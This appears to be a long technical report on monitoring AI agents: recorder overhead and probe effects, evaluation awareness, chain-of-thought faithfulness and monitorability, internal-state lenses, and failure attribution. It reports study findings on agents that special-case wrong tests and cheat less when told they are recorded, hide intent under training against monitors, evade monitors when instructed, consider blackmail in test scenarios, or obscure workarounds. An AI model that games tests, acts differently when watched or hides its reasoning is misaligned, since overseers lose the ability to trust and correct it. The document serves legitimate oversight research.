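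Finally, an agent may find signs that someone is recording it. Its instructions may mention monitoring, a tool's name may contain the word "audit", or an error message may come from the proxy rather than the provider. A packet capture on another machine leaves no such signs.

### Measured slowdowns

Delay is the easiest of these effects to measure. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. Bao and colleagues used similar tasks and five runs each. They tested both AgentLoupe and a capture-only version of it, which doesn't pass labels between processes and files, and included AgentSight for comparison.

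| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, capture only | AgentLoupe, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

The abstract of the AgentSight paper gives the overhead as "less than 3%", which describes the 2.9% average across the three tasks. Two of the tasks had overheads above that average.

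Compilation took an average of 22.97 seconds with the capture-only version of AgentLoupe and 23.00 seconds without any recorder. This 0.1% speedup is noise, because a recorder has no plausible way to make a compiler faster. Neither paper reports how much individual runs varied, so it is hard to tell how much noise the other figures contain. Bao and colleagues say that on longer tasks, differences in network speed and the number of model calls far outweigh the recorder's overhead.

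A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose an agent's completion times have a standard deviation of 10%. The difference between two averages of five runs then has a standard error of

10% × √(2/5) ≈ 6.3%

A true slowdown of 3% would be indistinguishable from chance. The 7.7% slowdown for compilation is more credible than the other figures because compiling involves few model calls and many system calls. Bao and colleagues attribute nearly all of this slowdown, which is less than two seconds, to passing labels along.

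### Why a small slowdown proves little

A recorder can slow an agent by 8% without doing harm if no step is close to a limit. The indenting wrapper adds only a millisecond, but it changes the answer.

Telling an agent that it is being recorded can change what it does without adding any delay, as Ghosh's main experiment shows. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked on 60 programming tasks, each with one test that expected a wrong result. A correct program could not pass, so Ghosh counted every pass as a cheat. The agent cheated on 22 tasks. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to its instructions, it cheated on 6. Ghosh repeated both versions and counted 24 cheats without the sentence and 6 with it. Every tool call was logged in both versions, so only the sentence differed.

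On tasks with correct tests, the agent passed 29 of 30 both with and without the notice. An operator who had checked the notice only on ordinary tasks like these would have concluded that it was harmless. A test of a recorder should therefore include tasks like those where the failure under investigation occurred.

Moving an agent to an environment where it is easier to record can change its behaviour too. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release by having it continue real ChatGPT conversations in a simulated environment. For one kind of misbehaviour, using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would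 have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was a part of the software that generated responses differently from the production system, which they have since fixed.

### Testing a recorder with paired runs

An operator can test for the probe effect by running the same tasks with and without the recorder:

1. Choose the tasks, and fix the versions of the model and the harness.
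2. Run each task once with the recorder and once without, close together in time and in random order.
3. Compare how often the agent succeeded, which tools it chose and how many steps it took.
4. Repeat some of the unrecorded runs to find out how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

The third step needs some information about the unrecorded runs. The final answer or a database can show whether the agent succeeded. The operator can find the tools and steps it used in the session files that the harness always writes, or in the provider's log, as long as the same source is available for both groups of runs.

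An agent's success rate can stay the same even when its behavior changes. When Sehgal and colleagues put the cut back into their harness, the agent succeeded about as often but made more tool calls. A recorder that had the same effect would give a misleading picture of how the agent normally works.

The number of runs needed for each group is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here p is the success rate without the recorder and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size δ. For an agent that succeeds in 70% of runs and a difference of 5 percentage points:

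n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 7.84 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,317

The operator needs about 1,300 runs with the recorder and as many without. At a little over two minutes each, the length of the longest task in the AgentSight tests, the runs would take about four days of continuous running. Because δ is squared, detecting a difference of 10 points takes only about 330 runs per group, and detecting one of 20 points takes about 80. Five runs per group, as in the AgentLoupe tests, are enough for a rough estimate of delay but nearly useless for comparing success rates. With so few runs, the comparison could miss the recorder's effect about half the time even if the recorder made every run fail.

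The formula treats the two groups as unrelated. Pairing can reduce the number of runs, because some tasks are easy enough to succeed every time and others fail every time, and neither kind tells the operator anything about the recorder. Only tasks with a different outcome in the two runs count. If these make up a share d of all tasks, the number of pairs is approximately

n = d(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

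With d = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 630 pairs, half as many as before.

In Ghosh's experiment, the agent stopped cheating on 16 of the 60 tasks when its instructions mentioned recording, and it didn't start cheating on any. If mentioning recording had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all 16 going in the direction Ghosh predicted would be 1/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. Sixty tasks were enough to detect the difference because it was so large, 27 percentage points.

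The fourth step of the test was also useful. Ghosh repeated the version without a notice on 20 tasks, and the number of cheats rose from 6 to 10 although nobody had changed anything. The rise could easily be chance, but an operator who saw it after installing a recorder might well blame the recorder.

A comparison that finds no difference may have missed a small one. If both groups of 1,317 runs succeeded 70% of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend 3.5 percentage points on either side of zero, so the operator could rule out only larger effects on these tasks.

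Checking for changes to the text takes much less work. The operator gives the harness the same stored tool result twice, once with the recorder and once without, and compares the two resulting model requests byte by byte. In the invoice run, this would expose the indenting wrapper immediately. It wouldn't detect timing effects.

### Whether models act differently when watched

Ghosh tried four sentences on the same 60 tasks, and all of them reduced cheating:

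| Sentence in the instructions | Cheats |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The last sentence worked best even though it doesn't mention an observer, so it's doubtful that the agent cheated less because it expected to be caught. The other sentences may only have reminded it that cheating was unwelcome, and Ghosh's data can't separate the two explanations.

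In another version, the instructions said that the session was recorded but offered the agent a second, supposedly private command line. The agent cheated on 4 tasks, never through the private command line. An agent avoiding detection might have moved some of its cheating there. But four cases is a very small sample, and the study had only a 41% chance of detecting a moderate shift. The experiments also covered only one model and one kind of cheating.

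The effect matters more to an investigator than its cause. If a company adds a recording notice only while it looks for a fault, the notice may make the fault rarer, so the fault's disappearance would not show that it is gone from ordinary runs. The company should include the notice in every run or in none.

Notices can also affect a model's style. For *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2. Some copies were told in their instructions that researchers were monitoring them, others that an automated system was, and others that nobody was. Over a debate, their vocabulary became 24% to 25% more varied under human monitoring, 22% under automated monitoring, and 18% with an audience that didn't evaluate them. Those with an audience wrote longer messages. The differences in vocabulary were only modestly significant (p = 0.031),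 and the results don't show whether an agent would do a task better or worse.

Most research in this area concerns tests rather than recording, but it is still relevant because investigators often reproduce failures in settings that resemble tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of various runs to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seems to have identified the tests by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`.

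A more careful imitation is much harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes a test environment with the same tools and request pattern as Claude Code, whose requests the researchers had inspected through a proxy. They ran ordinary tasks in it and asked models which of two transcripts came from the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models still recognised tests in which they could sabotage safety research, because the task was unusual.

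Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A suspicious task affects an agent equally in real use and in a recorded copy. Someone who sets up a recorded copy should therefore worry mainly about the environment, for instance fake tool results or a user who never behaves like a real one.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI added or removed reasoning text in which a model considered whether it was being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this changed how often the model took covert actions. Because the researchers changed the reasoning text themselves, the result is stronger evidence of an effect than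 a correlation would be. The 2026 paper also mentions experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) in which the effect of test awareness differed between models in both size and direction.

*SayDo* (2026) reports mixed results for models that control simulated robots. On hazardous tasks, 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs were unsafe when its reasoning text mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% when it did not, but the researchers saw no systematic effect of such mentions on outcomes. In one run, the model wrote that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated evaluation, then carried out the hazardous instruction. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and found that the ability to detect a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently.

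Even if a transcript doesn't mention suspicion, an investigator can't rule it out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open models with what they wrote. In every model, a simple classifier could use the internal activity to distinguish test questions from real conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the classifier's scores hardly predicted which responses did. The models therefore had information that their text rarely mentioned, but this doesn't prove that they were suspicious, because the internal difference may partly reflect what the questions look like.

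### Training on recorded reasoning

Recording can also affect a model after the run, if a developer uses the records for training. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's runs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader reads the reasoning text and lowers the score whenever the model writes about cheating. Training then rewards the model for not cheating, but also for cheating without writing about it. If the model learns to do the latter, its reasoning text will mention cheating less often even though it cheats as much as before.

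In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper by Baker and colleagues (2025), a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning text caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one given only the agent's actions and outputs, according to Ghosh's summary. With light training against such a monitor, the agent became more capable and better behaved, but with too much it kept cheating and hid its intentions. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier research as inconsistent on whether such training makes reasoning text less useful, so the damage isn't inevitable.

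Developers have also trained on reasoning text by accident. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had scored it in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well the text reveals misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees and notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

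In a separate post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research explains that if the reasoning text is misleading, an investigator may see the harmful action and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. Models that learn from the earlier model's reasoning text could inherit part of the problem.

Training can shape a model's reasoning text even when the developer doesn't grade its content. *Monitoring Monitorability* gives the example of length penalties, which encourage a model to write less. Fine-tuning on transcripts selected because they look clean could plausibly shape the reasoning too. A company that trains its own models should therefore keep diagnostic transcripts out of its training data. Recording calls to a provider's model doesn't change the model unless the provider trains on the data.

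### Choosing a method

The table ranks the methods from least to most intrusive. The ranking is based on how each method works, because none of these studies compared them all on the same runs. A badly written callback can change an agent's behavior more than a good proxy does.

| Method | How it can change a run | How much it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Files and logs that exist anyway | Not at all, if the agent can't read them | Much: often the full context and the actions of scripts |
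| Packet capture on a separate device, without keys | Hardly at all | Most: all message text and all local activity |
| Packet capture with exported keys | Slight load and one changed setting | Much: local tools and steps inside the harness |
| eBPF probes | Slowdowns of up to 8% in the tests above | Little, apart from steps in the harness's memory |
| Callbacks and spans | Delay, or a crash if the added code fails | Some: scripts and any step without a span |
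| Proxy | Delay, lost streaming, changed headers or caching | Much: local tools and calls that bypass it |
| Wrappers around tools | Changed results and errors | Some: functions without a wrapper and the actions of scripts |
| Telling the agent to keep a log | Different context and extra steps | Unpredictable: whatever the agent leaves out |

eBPF probes have the best balance, because they capture both messages and system activity for a modest delay. Adding a few spans that record only counts and sizes would cover much of what the probes miss inside the harness. The harness can send them in the background so that the agent doesn't wait for the trace store.

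An operator can also question the agent after the task, when the answer can no longer affect the work. Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed and why. In all 55 runs where one of three Claude models had cheated in the main study, the model mentioned the special case in its report. Sonnet and Opus, which accounted for 52 of those runs, had never mentioned it during the task. Ghosh also asked for "anything they should know", which invites disclosure, so a different question might have produced less candid reports.

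## What recorded reasoning text shows about the model's processing

Ghosh's agents wrote their final reports after finishing the work. Many models also write reasoning text, or a chain of thought, before each answer or tool call. In the invoice run, it might read "The tool returned 50 invoices of 1,000 euros each, so the total is 50,000 euros." This sentence shows an investigator what the model wrote, but it doesn't prove that the model reached the total this way, or rule out that something in its processing registered that the list might be incomplete.

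### Forms of reasoning text and who can read them

A transcript entry labelled "reasoning" can be any of these:

- **Raw reasoning text** is everything the model wrote before its answer or action. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually show it in full. DeepSeek-R1 is an example.
- **A provider's summary** is a shorter version that the provider produces for its customers, often with a second model. It can omit the one sentence an investigator needs.
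- **Encrypted reasoning** is a block of data that the harness stores and sends back with the next request, so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Only the provider can decrypt it.
- **Reconstructed reasoning** comes from another model, which infers an agent's likely reasons from the record of its run.

Watson reconstructs an agent's reasoning without using the agent's own account. AlSayyad and colleagues describe it as revealing implicit reasoning errors without changes to the agent's architecture. Reconstruction is useful when a model writes no reasoning text or the provider withholds it. For the invoice run, though, a second model reconstructing the reasoning would probably write that 50 invoices of 1,000 euros make 50,000, whether or not the first model had doubts about the list.

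| Form | Customer | Model's developer | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Only if the model or provider shows it | Yes, if it kept the text | Only with the developer's or customer's help |
| Summary | Usually | Yes | From the customer's logs |
| Encrypted | Can store it but not read it | Can decrypt it | Can collect it but not read it |
| Reconstructed | Can produce it from logs | Can produce it from logs | Can produce it from logs |

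Session files on a customer's computer may contain only a summary of the model's reasoning text, so an investigator should check whether the files hold the summary or the full text before drawing conclusions from an omission.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) explains that contributions to public incident databases are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning text. The paper recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Some developers already do this in particular cases. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research read agents' reasoning text when they investigated a 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

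Reading a model's reasoning text can change what an outside evaluator concludes from its actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a three-day test of the model by Apollo Research, which could read its reasoning text on two of the days. In one task, Astra gave false data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo does not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's intentions, partly because the model's reasoning text mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at a high reasoning setting. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning text, so it compared this rate with that of an older model, GPT-5.5, which was 27.7%.

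### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer and compare it with the text. Researchers therefore supply a reason themselves and check whether the text mentions it:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Since nothing else changed, the hint probably caused the switch.
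4. They check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = switches where the text acknowledges the hint / all switches

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran this experiment with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation may still be incomplete.

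Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the kind of hint. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Even if a model's reasoning text mentions every misleading hint, it may omit the helpful one that led to the answer.

Young repeated Chen's experiment with 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

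Models were least likely to acknowledge consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%). Opinion hints matter for agents because users often include a guess in their request. If a user asks an agent to confirm that a server crashed from lack of memory, and the agent agrees, its reasoning text may cite only the log files even if the user's guess influenced the answer.

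These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the texts. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large for the choice of method to explain.

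The reasoning text is still much more informative than the answer that follows it. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and only 28.6% of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap in open-weight models. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. This claim may be too strong, because an answer is usually much shorter and nobody asked the model to list its influences. A keyword search can also count texts in which the model never acknowledges that the hint made a difference. Even so, an investigator who has only the agent's final message has much less evidence.

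### When the text is useful evidence

The hint experiments mostly concern questions that a model can answer with little or no written reasoning. Longer tasks can require it, because a model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text contains part of the work.

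The best argument for relying on reasoning text is that it can help detect misbehaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal processing. Young attributes a version of this argument to Baker and colleagues, whose monitor detected more cheating when it had access to the text. An agent that plans a change to a large program over hundreds of steps will probably leave traces of the plan in its reasoning text, even if the text omits some of what influenced the plan.

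The opposing argument is that reasoning text can be coherent and relevant yet omit what determined the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research in which internal measurements showed that models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning. In such cases, the later text explains an answer the model already had.

Both arguments can be right about different tasks. For an investigator, a stated plan that matches the later actions is good evidence that the plan guided them, particularly if the task was too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. If the text doesn't mention a motive, that is much weaker evidence that the motive played no part.

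### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer what a model did from the available record. It is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because a text can omit many influences and still show that the model cheated.

To measure it, OpenAI had Sol act as a monitor and answer questions about another model's runs. Some questions were like those in the hint experiments, such as whether a piece of added information had changed an answer. Others concerned the method the model used or whether it had cheated. The monitor saw the reasoning text, the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI scored it with a measure called g-mean²:

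g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags every run has a true negative rate of zero and therefore scores zero, however many real cases it catches.

When the monitor saw only the reasoning text, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most text lengths. OpenAI traced most of the gap to Astra's shorter texts, which were also more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote long texts of similar length, which fits the argument that long reasoning makes good evidence.

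In two tests, the gap remained even for long texts. One test used health questions that included a patient's opinion. This added information changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning text gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra cited the added information in its final answers to these questions more often than Sol did. Young's models showed the opposite pattern, with more acknowledgements in the reasoning than in the answers, so both are worth reading.

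Wording can also mislead a reader. On programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol was more explicit that it was getting around a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. An investigator can avoid being misled by comparing the description with the code change.

Astra also followed instructions about its own reasoning text, such as to use only lowercase letters, much more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this much control over its reasoning text might be able to make the text misleading, though the test doesn't show that Astra does so in ordinary use. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes got past the company's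 monitors.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. Most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which Astra was instructed to evade. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI therefore released the model but called for auditing methods that go beyond reasoning text.

The more lasting problem may be that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it could do many more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. As models improve, the tasks for which reasoning text is most reliable may become a smaller share of what agents do.

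New designs could have the same effect. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes data through the same layers more than once and so allows more processing before the model writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause Astra's greater control over its text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Several OpenAI researchers had warned about this kind of loss in a paper they co-wrote in mid-2025, which, according to Gizmodo, described reasoning text as a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee agents.

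### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also measure what happens inside it. Heidari and colleagues did this with a classifier, which limited them to one question chosen in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a more general method, the Jacobian lens, which they tested on Anthropic's Claude models.

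After each layer, a model's state at one token is a long list of numbers. The lens estimates which words those numbers make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. To build it, the researchers measured how small changes to the state at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts. They then calculated a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

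scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the state after the chosen layer, J contains the averaged effects, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final state into token scores. The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The result is a ranked list of words.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of replacement produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 similar prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the model used the intermediate concept.

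The lens can help when a transcript fits two explanations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about AI research and testers gave it invented results. The model instead reported other news, which was also invented. An investigator couldn't tell from the transcript whether the model had overlooked the results or rejected them. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack.

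Researchers with internal access can also test whether a reason the model gives in its text affects its behavior. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, it mentioned in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. After researchers removed the internal representations of words such as "fictional" and "scenario", it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its belief that it was in a test had therefore contributed to its restraint, but wasn't the only reason for it, since the model still refrained in most runs.

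The words the lens shows can be ambiguous. When Claude Opus 4.6 corrected a tool's wrong result without telling the user, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. Someone who saw only the word might have taken it as proof that the model planned to deceive.

The lens also lists separate words without showing how they relate, handles multi-token concepts poorly, and sometimes gives results nobody can interpret. Much of a model's processing bypasses the representations the lens reads. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model was working on a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish. A word's absence from the list, like its absence from reasoning text, is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't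 using the concept. Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

The method requires the model's parameters, which for most commercial models only the developer has. The internal state of a past run is rarely saved, but the developer can recompute it fairly closely by giving the same version of the model exactly the same tokens. This requires the complete context, including any raw reasoning text the model read back, so a truncated log can make internal measurements impossible too.

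### What the invoice run requires

An investigator can explain the wrong total from the API call logs alone, which show that the harness cut the list and that the model added up the remaining invoices correctly.

Reasoning text might help explain why the model gave no warning. A line such as "The list seems to stop early, but I'll give the total" would be good evidence that the model had noticed the problem. If the text expressed no doubt, the question would remain open, particularly because a model can add up 50 equal amounts while writing very little. The lens could show a word such as "incomplete" at the end of the list, but the absence of that word wouldn't settle the question either.

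A developer who wants to prevent the error can test a possible remedy by running the same request with and without "73 invoices" at the top of the list. With enough runs of each version, the final answers alone would show whether the model gives a warning when it has the count.

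## Finding the step that caused a failure

A failed run can contain many mistakes, and most of them may not matter. Annotators for *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) marked every failure in 44 unsuccessful runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and read files, and found 295, nearly seven per run. An investigator who wants to prevent the next failure has to find the mistake that caused the run to fail. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step responsible.

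### First error, decisive error and first symptom

Three steps in a failed run are easy to confuse:

- The **first error** is the earliest mistake, whether or not it did any harm.
- The **decisive error** is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.
- The **first symptom** is the step where the failure becomes visible, for example through an error message.

In one Magentic-One run, the web-browsing agent failed, but the coordinating agent switched to the file-reading agent and recovered. The task failed only later, because of an error about a file that an agent had made up. In another run, the coordinator wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that assumption. The visible failure came at step 51, when a safety policy blocked the run.

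The definition of the decisive error comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. An agent's mistake at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

The steps before t stay the same, and the steps after it change as needed to be correct. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

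This definition assumes that everything goes well after the correction, which a real agent can't guarantee. It also covers only the actions of agents. In the invoice run, the harness cut the list between two model calls. An investigator who could blame only the model would have to choose the second call, where the model could have asked for the rest of the list. If the harness's steps count too, the cut is both the first error and the decisive one.

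Every step finished normally, so the run has no first symptom. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts such silent failures with those of ordinary programs, which report an exception at the point of failure.

### How well models find the step in a transcript

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 came from teams of agents that an algorithm had assembled, each for a single question, and 58 came from Magentic-One. The algorithm's teams took at most ten steps. The Magentic-One runs averaged 52 steps, and the longest took 130, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

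Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took about 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels until they discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of having GPT-4o find the same agent and step. In the first, it read the whole transcript at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it identified. In the third, it repeatedly split the transcript in two and selected the half where it located the mistake. The table gives its accuracy when it wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

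| Method | Agent, algorithm's teams | Step, algorithm's teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole transcript | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

With the whole transcript, GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time, well above chance. But on the short runs, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing. Knowing the task's correct answer helped. When GPT-4o read these runs one step at a time, it raised the accuracy of finding the right step from 15.3% to 25.5%. Averaged over both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer, the best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

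The task was much harder on longer runs. On Magentic-One runs of 93 steps or more, step accuracy was close to zero for every method. A near miss can still save an investigator some reading. When given the whole transcript, GPT-4o chose a step within five of the correct one in 43.1% of the Magentic-One runs.

Later methods do better. *FALAT* (2026), which uses the dependencies between steps to guide its search, found the right step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted system's runs. Claude Sonnet 4 without this method found it in 38.8% and 18.9%. *FALAT* found the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0%, but it still named the wrong step in most runs.

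### Checking each step against constraints

A model that reads a long transcript can easily overlook a contradiction between two distant steps. AgentRx therefore looks for contradictions before it asks a model for a verdict:

1. It converts the run's log into a common format.
2. A model writes general constraints from the tool definitions and, if there is one, the company's policy for the agent. A constraint might require every tool call to have valid arguments.
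3. At each step, the model writes further constraints based on the task and what has happened so far.
4. AgentRx checks the constraints that apply to the step, using code for exact conditions and a model for the others. It records each violation with the evidence.
5. A model acting as judge reads the run, the violations and a checklist of failure types. It picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure, and can disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

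In one example, an agent in an online shop told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's response and showed that the agent's number was wrong.

Barke and colleagues tested the method on 170 failed runs with GPT-5. They looked for the first failure the agent didn't recover from. Who&When has a slightly different target, so the scores are not comparable with FALAT's.

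| Runs | Median length | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from two older datasets | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The AgentRx column shows the best setting for each group, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. On the cloud incidents, the best setting used the checklist without the violations. Accuracy there is probably high largely because the runs are short, so a judge has only a few steps to choose from. A diagnosis with AgentRx cost about 18 cents in its cheaper mode, compared with 5 cents for the judge alone.

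A real violation can also lead the judge to mistake a symptom for the cause. In the run with the missing PDF, AgentRx attributed the failure to the block at step 51 instead of the false assumption that started the problem.

In the invoice run, a constraint that checked the total against the list in the context would pass, because 50 invoices of 1,000 euros add up to 50,000 euros. AgentRx could catch the error by comparing the number of invoices before and after the harness processed them, but only if the log contained both lists.

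### High scores without checking the run

Labelling real failures takes a long time, so some newer benchmarks insert an error into a run at a known step. Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels of this kind. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether a program could score well on such benchmarks without comparing steps.

For one of the benchmark's agents, which plays a text game, the reasoning text stopped after the inserted error in nearly every run. A rule that picked the last step with reasoning text identified the error in 99.7% of 311 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored only 56% to 59% and didn't rely on this flaw. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

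Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. Adding the same text lowered their scores by 31 to 99 points. The models had mostly learned where the reasoning stops, which wouldn't help them find a real error.

A lenient scoring rule can hide similar problems. On Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to identify the set of faulty agents, blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2% under a rule that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only exact matches counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

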